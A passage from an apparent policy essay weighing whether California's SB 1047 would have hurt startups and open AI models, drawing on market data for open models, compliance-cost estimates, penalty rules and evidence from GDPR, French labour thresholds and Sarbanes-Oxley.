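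Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and tested it for the most severe risks under its own published framework. Zuckerberg had also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). SB 1047 would have required similar work, so that work alone evidently doesn't stop Meta from publishing a large model. But Meta wrote these rules itself, and the attorney general can't use them to sue Meta over what someone does with an altered copy.

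SB 1047 might not have covered Muse Spark Open. Meta's announcement gives no figure for training compute, but a common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token. By that rule, a model with 42 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, roughly 30 times the 13 trillion in the leaked specifications for GPT-4. This estimate is not conclusive because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of compute. Still, the most capable American open model of 2026 may well have been below the threshold that people in 2024 expected to cover Meta's next generation.

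The page for *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), a podcast episode from the investment firm a16z, attributes the decline of American open models to "regulatory fear" and describes American companies as silent after Llama 3. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. When a16z published the page in January 2026, Meta had already released Llama 4 and OpenAI had released two open models. Meta then returned to open weights in August 2026, when a narrower AI safety law was in force in California. Fear of future laws may have influenced some decisions, but Zuckerberg's public reason for caution in 2025 was the danger of the models, and Meta's competitive position explains much of the rest.

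The episode is poor evidence about what Meta would have done if Newsom had signed the bill. Meta kept its best model closed without the law, so it might have done the same under the law, and opponents would then have blamed SB 1047. The added liability might also have kept Muse Spark closed for good. Meta changed its policy twice in about a year, so it was probably close to undecided, and a modest legal risk matters most to a company that is undecided.

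### What startups used instead

Opponents were roughly right that startups depended on Meta in 2024. Llama was the leading family of open models and was still the most popular one among businesses in 2025, according to survey-based estimates by Menlo Ventures. Menlo, a venture firm, has an interest in how the market looks because it has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models. Its surveys also cover established businesses more than startups.

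In mid-2025, according to BigDATAwire, Menlo estimated that open models' share of business use had fallen from 19 percent to 13 percent in six months as closed models pulled ahead in performance. By the end of the year the share was 11 percent, a drop AIgazine linked to the lack of a major Llama update since April. This is the nearest thing to a test of the opponents' fear, because the leading supplier of open models faltered and within a year many of the businesses using them had switched to closed ones.

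Chinese developers then took most of the market. Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026 and published the results in *2026* (2026). It estimated that Chinese models received 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models, according to 岳's Chinese newspaper report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, received 61 percent, and Llama received 7 percent.

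Other companies measure how much their own customers use open models. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks how many of its AI-buying customers pay for services that host open and Chinese models (Fortune, 2026). Databricks, a data software company, measures how much of its customers' AI traffic goes to open models (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
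|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of tokens at US companies (Menlo, reported by 岳) | 11%, September 2025 | 19%, September 2026 |
| Open models' share of spending on models (Menlo, reported by 岳) | 6%, September 2025 | 4%, September 2026 |
| AI-buying businesses that pay for model-hosting services (Ramp, reported by Fortune) | 4.5%, January 2026 | 6.1%, July 2026 |
| Open models' share of customers' tokens (Databricks, reported by Blake) | 7.3%, July 2026 | 30.9%, November 2026 |

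The levels differ because each company sees different customers, but use of open models rose on every measure except their share of spending, which fell because they became so cheap. Menlo put the average price of open models at $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models. A startup that processed 100 billion tokens a month would pay $13,000 for open models and $70,000 for closed ones. The two averages cover models of different quality, so the gap overstates what a startup would lose by switching, but the extra cost to a small company could still equal the salaries of several engineers.

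Figures for startups alone are scarce. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, estimated that up to 80 percent of the startups that pitched to the firm and used open models, a minority of those pitching, used Chinese ones. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) repeated a widely quoted version that applied the figure to all startups pitching to the firm, which Casado later clarified. The estimate was also only his impression of companies that came to one firm. The evidence is firmer for Cursor, an AI programming tool. Its developer built Composer 2, a model released in March 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026).

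Developers also download and use many Chinese open models. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, cited by VC Cafe, found that new Chinese models had 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to 2025, just ahead of American developers' 15.8 percent. By spring 2026, Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41 percent, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The two figures may not count the same thing, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay for the models they run, Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

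American companies other than Meta also kept releasing open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025, and Google and Nvidia have continued their Gemma and Nemotron families. Most of these are much smaller than the companies' best closed models, but a small model is enough for many startups. Axios pointed out that most corporate AI work, such as summarizing documents or answering customers, doesn't need the smartest model.

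Meta closed its best model for a while, and the open models available to startups got better and cheaper. This weakens the prediction that startups would be left with nothing if Meta closed its models. SB 1047 would have done little to stop the supply of Chinese open models. DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost was a small fraction of the bill's threshold, and even if a larger Chinese model had been covered, California would have struggled to collect a penalty from a developer with no business in the state.

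However, nobody could have counted on this in the summer of 2024. The replacement took a year or more to arrive, a long time for a startup that needs a model immediately. Chinese developers could also study each Llama release, and some might have progressed more slowly if Meta had stopped releasing its models in 2024.

Relying on foreign models is also risky. By August 2026 some people in American politics were discussing a ban on open models, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, and Zuckerberg felt the need to argue against restricting foreign ones. A startup that depended on Kimi could lose access to it through a federal decision, just as opponents of SB 1047 had feared that the bill would make startups lose access to Llama.

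Some American startups are trying to build open alternatives to the Chinese models, but venture investors have shown little interest in funding them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026). If one of these startups had raised enough to train a covered model, SB 1047 would have given it the same responsibility as Meta for other people's copies of its model, but the startup would have had far less money to pay for a mistake.

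## What compliance would have cost a new competitor at the frontier

A startup that trained a covered model would have had the same duties as Google, because SB 1047 made no allowance for a developer's age, revenue or number of employees. This supports Midha's description of the bill as a regressive tax. Any such startup would already have been paying more than $100 million for one training run, so whether compliance would have kept newcomers out depends on how much it would have added to that cost.

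### Which costs grow with the model

Writing the safety and security protocol is mostly a fixed cost. The California Legislature's enrolled text listed nine things the document had to do, and few of them take longer for a bigger training run. In a July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months on the company's own policy but still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch.

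Anthropic had no earlier policy to copy, but a later entrant could have started from the protocols that the bill would have required its competitors to publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has since published free templates. Its *Safety and Security Framework* is in the public domain, and its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a sample policy for companies behind the leaders. A company using either would still need a lawyer, and METR warns that nobody has checked the *Safety and Security Framework* against the legal requirements it is based on.

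A company running its model on one rented cluster would have spent little to be able to shut the model down, since it could already stop its own jobs. A company running copies in more places would have spent more.

Cybersecurity could easily have been the largest expense. The bill required "reasonable" protections suited to the model's risks, including against "advanced persistent threats", its term for highly skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The cost would have depended on how dangerous the weights would be if stolen, and on how many people and machines could reach them. A startup with 20 employees has fewer accounts to protect than Google, but Google already has a security department. Even without the bill, any company would want to guard weights that cost $100 million to make, though perhaps not well enough to stop a government.

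More capable models need more testing, and developers would have had to test each new covered model. A large company that released four covered models in a year would have paid for more rounds of testing than a startup that released one, but it would probably have paid less per model because it could reuse its staff and software.

The yearly audit would have been closer to a fixed cost. Auditors would have had to examine a developer's compliance and internal controls, which should take less time at a small company, but few firms could do the work. When the California State Assembly considered audits for a later bill in 2025, its privacy committee wanted to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. SB 1047's audits would have begun in January 2026, and a startup competing with the largest labs for the same few auditors might have had to pay a high fee.

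The other paperwork was smaller: an annual statement to the attorney general, an internal channel for employees' complaints, and incident reports. The 72-hour deadline for those reports would have been harder on a small team, because the engineers fixing the problem might also have had to write the report. Even Anthropic, with hundreds of employees, asked for 15 days instead.

Many of these costs would have recurred. Even a startup that trained only one covered model would have needed annual reviews and audits.

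### Published estimates for similar rules

The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. It covers the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose AI models, which called for testing, independent experts, technical documentation and a quality management system. These requirements predate and differ from the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission released in July 2025, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act.

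The Future Society assumed that internal tests of a model trained with 10^24 operations would require five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries, and that the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute. It also assumed that a model trained with 10^26 operations would have a 90 percent chance of needing a second external evaluation.

| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
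|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| External testing | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €824,000 | about €1.41 million |

Compute rises a hundredfold between the two columns, while the total cost of compliance rises by about 70 percent. If these estimates are even roughly right, opponents were correct that compliance would be proportionally more expensive for smaller developers.

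The Future Society put the cost of compliance at €1.41 million and called it "negligible", at 0.07 percent of the investment in a 10^26 model. That investment, almost €2 billion, included buying all the chips and other hardware and paying a year's salaries. SB 1047 counted only the cost of renting the computing power. At the exchange rate The Future Society used, €1.41 million is about $1.5 million, or 1.5 percent of a $100 million training run. That share is still small, but it is about 20 times the 0.07 percent The Future Society reported.

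The estimate also leaves out work that The Future Society expected developers to do anyway. It includes five extra testers, who would join an existing "red-teaming system", a team that tries to make the model misbehave. The Future Society said all the affected companies already had such a team, but a new competitor might have to build one first. The total includes no separate allowance for cybersecurity either.

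An early version of New York's RAISE Act, another state bill on frontier models, was close to SB 1047. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading language models to estimate from the bill's text how long a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, took the wide range as a sign of uncertainty. The range is also a reason not to rely on these estimates, which are not evidence of what any company has spent.

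New York has since amended the RAISE Act. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amended text copies its main framework requirements from California's 2025 law. Rinehart's figures therefore fit SB 1047 better than they fit the current RAISE Act.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a federal rule much lighter than SB 1047. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that the reports would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. Rinehart (2025) calculated in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this comes to 333 hours each for 15 companies.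 For five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

Trade groups told the department that its figure was much too low. Rinehart also cites an outside guess of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but it came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments business. Official paperwork estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Rinehart describes a federal review that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

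### What $5 million a year would have meant

Suppose that compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, whatever the size of its model. That is more than three times the total in The Future Society's estimate, so it leaves some room for security and for a safety team hired from scratch. The table also shows a lower and a much higher figure.

| Compliance cost per year | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of a $1 billion training run |
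|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| $5 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| $20 million | 20% | 2% |

For the startup with the $100 million run, a $5 million compliance cost would have been equivalent to paying $2.10 per H100-hour instead of $2.00. For the company with the $1 billion run, it would have been equivalent to paying $2.01. The difference is real, but a startup could gain or lose more than 10 cents an hour when negotiating with its cloud provider.

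A startup that trained one covered model and sold it for three years would have spent $5 million a year on compliance, or $15 million in total, which is 15 percent of the cost of the training run. But a frontier company spends far more than the cost of its final run, and $5 million is a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2023.

A company planning a run just above the threshold could also have avoided the duties by spending slightly less. For example, it could have cut a $103 million run to $99 million, giving up about 4 percent of its computing power. A startup that needed a $300 million run to compete could not have done this, but $5 million in compliance costs would have been only 1.7 percent of its training cost.

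Delay could have been more expensive than compliance work. Training with 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,000 H100s, which cost about $1.5 million a day at $2 an hour each. If a startup had left them idle for four days while it finished its safety protocol, it would have lost about $6 million.

The July text made such a delay more likely because it required developers to specify their tests before training. Anthropic objected that nobody could list every test in detail before a run lasting several months. Calvin explained that the August amendments let developers record the specific tests before release instead.

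Testing could still have delayed a release. The Future Society assumed more than five months of internal testing for a model trained with 10^26 operations, although a company could do some of it during training. Google can sell its older models while it tests a new one, but a startup with only one model has nothing else to sell.

### Lawyers, staff and the example of Magic

a16z complained that startups would have to hire costly outside counsel, and Rinehart's figure of 2,810 hours allows a rough estimate of that cost. The work would cost about $283,000 at lawyers' wages of about $101 an hour, a rate from a California study he cites. If an outside firm did all of it at an assumed $1,000 an hour, the startup would pay $2.8 million.

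A company without its own lawyers might pay ten times as much for the same work, so a16z had a point. Yet even the larger sum is 2.8 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, and a startup would not need lawyers for most of the testing and security work.

a16z also warned that competitors could obtain a startup's secrets by requesting its safety documents from the state. The enrolled bill exempted protocols and audit reports from California's public records law, and let developers remove trade secrets from the published copies.

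Anthropic had more direct experience with this kind of work. In its July letter, it called its own safety policy "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. This offers only limited support for the bill, because Anthropic was describing a policy it had written for itself, and it opposed the bill as it then stood.

Anthropic's August letter to Newsom is better evidence because it concerns the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", but Anthropic was an established lab whose safety policy was nearly a year old. It still worried that unclear audit rules could distract auditors from the main safety questions, and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

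Magic, a San Francisco startup that builds AI models for writing software, was much smaller, with 23 employees in August 2024 and $465 million raised, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Gen AI startup Magic partners with Google Cloud, closes $320m funding round*. It had already published an "AGI Readiness Policy" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Anthropic listed this policy with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as broadly similar in spirit to the protocols SB 1047 required.

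Magic's policy is good evidence that a very small company could write a protocol. It is weaker evidence about the other duties, because a voluntary policy does not subject a company to state-mandated audits or to a lawsuit from the attorney general for failing to take reasonable care.

Magic is also evidence against the Commerce Department's view that small businesses would not reach 10^26 operations. The department defined a small business as one with up to 1,500 employees and $47 million in annual revenue. Magic had far fewer employees and, as a young company, probably less revenue, but it had raised enough money for a $100 million training run.

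For such a company, $5 million is about 1 percent of the money it has raised. Staff would be harder to spare, because the five testers in The Future Society's estimate would make up more than a fifth of Magic's workforce and would need over five months to test a 10^26 model. NVCA's point about small teams is therefore stronger than the argument about legal fees. Magic could have hired more people, but specialists in testing AI for dangerous abilities are scarce, and the large labs want them too.

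### Large companies' protocols as the standard

Other companies' spending could also have affected what a startup needed to spend. Section 22606(b) listed four things for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One, in paragraph (3), was whether the developer's protocol was worse than, as good as or better than the protocols of other companies whose models were about as powerful. The others were the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

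The bill would have allowed a company's safety protocol to be compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, regardless of company size. If a startup with 30 employees had trained a model as capable as Google's and an accident had followed, the attorney general could have compared the two companies' protocols. If Google had 50 people testing each model for help with biological weapons and the startup had three, the startup would have had to explain why three were enough. If the large labs later doubled their testing, the startup's protocol would have looked worse even if it had stayed the same.

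A safety standard that could rise every year would have been a more serious problem for an entrant than the cost of writing a protocol. Section 22603(i) would have added to the problem by requiring developers to consider "industry best practices", which in a new field are mostly the practices of the few companies already in it.

Several things would have limited the effect. Under the bill, all four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could have decided that an inferior protocol was still good enough. The comparison concerned quality and implementation, not staff size or spending, so a small team with a better test could have compared favorably. The startup could also have copied methods from its competitors' published protocols, though redactions might have hidden the most useful details.

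The comparison could even have helped a newcomer by letting it show that its precautions matched those of OpenAI and Google. Otherwise, a jury might have measured the startup against an ideal that no company met. Courts in negligence cases often hear evidence about what others in an industry do, so deleting paragraph (3) would not have kept such comparisons out of court.

### Penalties and damages

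A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute the first time and up to 30 percent after that.

| Cost of training compute | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
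| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

Unlike the cost of an audit, the penalty would have grown in proportion to the training run. It would still have hurt a startup more than Google, which could easily have paid $30 million. The maximum penalty for four separate violations would have equaled the cost of the training compute.

A startup that filed its annual statement late and harmed nobody would not have owed any of this. A court order would also have been unlikely because, as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant one only when there is a threat of irreparable injury.

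Damages were the larger danger because the bill did not cap them and allowed punitive damages. Some harms counted as critical only if they caused at least $500 million in damage, which was more than Magic had ever raised. Google could have paid a judgment of that size, but it would have bankrupted Magic.

Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose. A startup with $50 million left cannot pay a $500 million judgment, so the threat of damages gives it less reason to be careful than it gives Google. The bill would have partly addressed this by letting courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately structured themselves to avoid liability. That clause would have posed little risk to an investor that had merely bought shares in the startup.

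### Whether founders could have gone to jail

Y Combinator's warning that developers could go to jail was based on the perjury clause, which applied to the senior officer who certified a covered developer's compliance. At a startup, that officer would often have been a founder.

In his July reply, Wiener called the warning "absolutely untrue". Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath. A founder who swore that a model could not help anyone make a nerve agent would commit perjury if they knew the company's own tests had shown that it could, but not if honest tests had missed the danger, even if an attack followed.

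a16z largely accepted this. Its August letter described Wiener as "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but added that the legal standard in California is willfulness: a person must be willing to make the statement and must know the relevant facts. On that standard too, a founder who merely failed to predict misuse would not have committed perjury, so Y Combinator's claim was wrong.

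A narrower argument from a16z concerned what officers would have had to certify. They would have had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might cause, and the risk that their protocol would fail to prevent them. These are matters of judgment, and a16z feared that an officer who left out some remote disaster might face prosecution. Such a case would have been very hard to prove, because prosecutors would have had to show that the officer knew the statement was false.

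Fear of such a case could still have cost money. a16z expected lawyers to tell startups to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less useful to the state. It cited research on financial reporting that found analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount.

Wiener understated the criminal risk when he wrote that it "simply does not exist in the bill". The risk existed, but only for people who lied. The official digest of the April text described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury".

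The August amendments removed the clause, as Anthropic had asked, so officers would have signed only an ordinary statement of compliance. Calvin wrote that the amended bill created no new criminal liability and that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would cover the statements. So a founder who knowingly lied to the attorney general could still have been in legal trouble.

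## What earlier regulations did to small firms and competition

SB 1047 never took effect, so the best evidence on whether such a law protects large companies from competition comes from earlier regulations. The European Union's data protection law covers companies of every size, while French labor law and American accounting rules exempt companies below a threshold, as SB 1047 would have.

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Companies that handle Europeans' personal data must protect it, limit what they collect, and let people see, correct or delete their records. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Even a two-person startup with European users has to comply, whereas SB 1047 would have put no duties on most startups. The GDPR's direct costs are therefore a poor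 guide to SB 1047's. But the GDPR also changed how investors and customers behaved, and opponents of SB 1047 feared similar indirect harm.

### Venture investment in Europe

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared startup funding in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. They attributed any additional decline in the EU to the GDPR. This inference is valid only if funding in the two places would otherwise have moved together, as it had in the months before.

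The results have changed as the economists added data and refined the comparison. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal *Marketing Science*, reports the figures from the published version. A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, separated American investors from European ones. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) then revised the follow-up to compare industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both the United States and Europe. That comparison excludes the effect of anything that affected all European startups equally.

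| Version | Period | Change after the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, first draft | July 2017 to September 2018 | 17.6% fewer deals per week in the EU, relative to the US |
| Published version, reported by INFORMS | January 2014 to April 2019 | 26.1% fewer deals per month in the EU, relative to the US |
| Jia and colleagues, follow-up | 2014 to 2019 | 20.6% fewer EU deals led by US investors; 13.0% fewer by EU investors, which could be chance |
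| Jin and colleagues, revised follow-up | 2014 to 2019 | 19.2% fewer funding rounds with US investors and no EU investor, in data-heavy European industries |

The main weakness of the first two estimates is that some investment may have moved from the EU to the US, which would make the EU's loss look larger than it was. Suppose each had 100 deals a month and the GDPR moved 10 of them from the EU to the US. The EU would have lost 10 percent of its deals, but its 90 deals would be 18 percent fewer than the US's 110. The published version reports similar results when comparing the EU with the rest of the world excluding the US, which makes this less of a worry.

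The evidence that the youngest companies suffered most is also weaker than the headlines suggest, because the results differ between versions of the paper. In the published version, deals for ventures up to three years old fell by 30.3 percent, somewhat more than the average. In the first draft, they fell by 19 percent, while deals for companies at least nine years old fell by almost 30 percent and deals for companies in between showed no significant change.

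NVCA and a16z could fairly cite this research as evidence that regulation can drive investors away. The follow-up suggests that distance was part of the reason, since American investors pulled back more than European ones and more often joined deals that a European investor led. A nearby investor can more easily check whether a startup complies with local law. Much of the American venture industry is near California's startups, so distance would probably have mattered less there.

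The GDPR also gave investors a reason to worry about almost any startup that handled personal data. Under SB 1047, an investor in a company that spent $5 million on training could have seen from the budget that the company had no duties as a developer. The European results are more relevant to a company like Magic, which had raised enough money to train a covered model and would have needed more to keep going.

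### Apps that closed and apps that never opened

Engine's main argument was that legal duties would discourage companies from building models. The most striking evidence for an effect like this comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 percent.

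Some of the missing apps would have found users. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues concluded that developers can't predict well which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters half of new apps also deters many that would have succeeded. The same could be true of AI startups, which is a good reason not to dismiss deterrence just because the companies it stops are small.

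However, the study has no proper control group, as its authors acknowledge. They compared apps by developers in the EU with apps from six non-EU countries, including India, Japan and Israel. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42 percent of the EU apps disappeared, against 38 to 50 percent in the other countries. The authors think the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide change unrelated to the GDPR would have produced the same pattern.

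Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed to such a change. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard. It then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in its app store's ten-year history. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop.

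Janßen and colleagues found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as other apps. The GDPR could explain this, but so could Google's own purge of apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. Janßen and colleagues date that purge to 2017, but the Oxford researchers think Google carried out most of it in 2018.

The drop in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because new apps fell by about half on Apple's store too. The drop began in 2017, which could mean that developers were preparing for the GDPR or that the app boom was ending anyway. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. So the GDPR did stop some apps, but the headline figures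 probably overstate how many.

Even the higher estimates do not imply that SB 1047 would have halved the number of companies training frontier models. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, and many probably earned so little that a few days of legal work would have wiped out their profit. A company that can pay $100 million for a training run is much less likely to give up over compliance costs of a few million dollars.

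### Websites that kept Google and dropped smaller suppliers

The GDPR also changed which companies won business. Websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and many of these suppliers collect visitors' personal data. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4.

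Smaller suppliers lost the most, and the market became more concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among 100 companies scores 100. The index rose 17 percent for web suppliers as a whole, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent for advertising suppliers. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and another advertising supplier, and then dropped one of them, kept Google about 99 percent of the time.

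No regulator had told websites to prefer Google. The increase did not depend on whether websites asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites made the choice rather than their visitors. A website manager worried about legal trouble may well keep a large supplier because its product is better or because it seems more likely to comply. This is the closest parallel to the fear that SB 1047 would help large companies indirectly, without putting any duties on their smaller customers.

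By the end of 2018, concentration among web suppliers had returned to its old level overall, though it was still about 6 percent higher in advertising. But the study had no control group and only one set of measurements from before the GDPR took effect, so the results from the first week are more reliable than those from December. The study also counted websites rather than money, so it could not show whether prices rose.

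Weak enforcement may partly explain the rebound. European regulators did not fine any company in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have decided they had cut more suppliers than necessary. Concentration lasted longest in advertising, which was also getting the most attention from regulators. If California had enforced SB 1047 more strictly, a shift toward large companies might have lasted longer.

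SB 1047 would have given customers less reason to make that shift. Websites could face GDPR fines, but a startup that used a lab's model would have had no developer duties under SB 1047, and the lab could not have passed its liability to the startup by contract. A hospital might still have preferred Google to a young lab because a lawsuit could bankrupt the lab. But the published audits might have helped a little-known developer win over cautious customers.

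Opponents of SB 1047 also worried about supply, especially that Meta would stop releasing open models. Johnson and colleagues studied how customers chose among suppliers that were still available, so their results can't show whether Meta would have stopped.

### Regulation across the whole economy

Far fewer Americans start companies than a generation ago, and some people blame regulation. In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) tested this by comparing industries. They used RegData, a dataset that measures how much federal regulation applies to each industry by analyzing the text of the rules. They found no significant link between the amount of regulation and the rates at which businesses opened, created jobs or cut them between 1999 and 2011.

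This is evidence against the idea that regulation always favors established companies. It is much weaker evidence about any particular law, because a dataset built from the text of regulations can't measure how much a rule costs. A page of labeling rules may count as much as a page that closes factories. But other researchers have found that regulation affects how many firms open, particularly small ones, so the question isn't settled even for the economy as a whole.

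In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated the share of companies' wage bills spent on complying with regulations, using data on the jobs at each workplace and the tasks those jobs involve. From 2002 to 2014, the average share was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent.

In the published version of the paper, Trebbi and Zhang found that mid-sized companies spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. If compliance were simply a fixed cost, the smallest companies would spend the largest share. Companies with around 500 employees spend a share about 47 percent higher than the smallest companies and, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, about 18 percent higher than large ones. So if a small company spent 2 percent of its wages on compliance, a mid-sized one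 would spend about 2.9 percent and a large one about 2.5 percent.

The paper suggests that exemptions and differences in enforcement may help explain this pattern. Many rules exempt the smallest companies, and the largest ones can spread fixed costs over more workers, but a company that has just outgrown its exemptions has neither advantage.

Under SB 1047, a startup with a $100 million training run would have counted as a mid-sized company, too big for the exemption but much smaller than Google, even if it had only 20 or 30 employees. This gives some support to a16z's complaint about fixed costs, but it also shows how much difference an exemption can make to companies small enough to qualify.

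Two limits of the study could make regulation look easier on small companies than it is. First, it leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, whom small companies may rely on more than large ones do. This may not matter much, because industry surveys cited in a Cato Institute brief by the same researchers put outside advisers at only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. Second, the study can't count companies that never opened because of regulation.

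### Companies that stay just below a threshold

An exemption protects small companies, but it can also give them a reason to stay small. In France, many labor rules apply once a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the government detailed information about its workers.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French companies from 1995 to 2007. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. The United States had no such bulge. Economists call this crowding "bunching" and can use it to estimate what a rule costs. Companies would have no reason to stay below a rule's size threshold if crossing it cost nothing, so a large bulge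 suggests an expensive rule.

By this method, the estimated cost of the rules to companies above the line was equal to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. Small companies gained in the model because larger companies hired fewer people, which held down the wages that all companies paid, including small ones that did not have to follow the rules. In the version where wages can fall freely, small companies' profits rose by about 7 percent and large companies' profits fell by more than 1 percent.

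This is the opposite of regulation that protects large companies from competition. But the rules also kept some of the most productive companies too small, at an estimated total loss of 3.4 percent of France's GDP. That estimate depends heavily on the model, and falls to 1.3 percent if wages are fully flexible. It also assumes that company sizes would otherwise have followed the usual smooth pattern, because there was no France without the rules to compare with.

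Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American accounting law, is a closer parallel to SB 1047's yearly audits. It requires public companies to assess their own financial controls and have an outside auditor check that assessment. Regulators repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted those companies from the auditor's check, according to the Government Accountability Office.

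Some companies seem to have stayed under $75 million on purpose. Compared with similar companies, they invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, and reported lower earnings and more bad news. A company that cuts useful investment to avoid an audit saves the audit fee but loses the returns on that investment.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found that companies bunched below several thresholds that American regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. From the amount of bunching, it estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value. Columbia Business School, where Xiao works, gives 4.3 percent for the median company and 1.2 to 1.8 percent for companies near certain thresholds. Like the French estimates, these figures come from a model of how companies weigh the costs of crossing a threshold, and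 companies near a threshold may differ from the median company.

The rules had more effect on whether private companies went public than on whether public companies left the stock market. According to a brief for the Cato Institute, this is because some costs come up front, and a company that is already public can't recover them by leaving. This supports Engine's view that regulation discourages newcomers more than it burdens companies already in the market. But Ewens and colleagues concluded that regulation explains only a small part of why the number of American public companies has fallen by about half since the 1990s.

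### Whether developers would have trained smaller models

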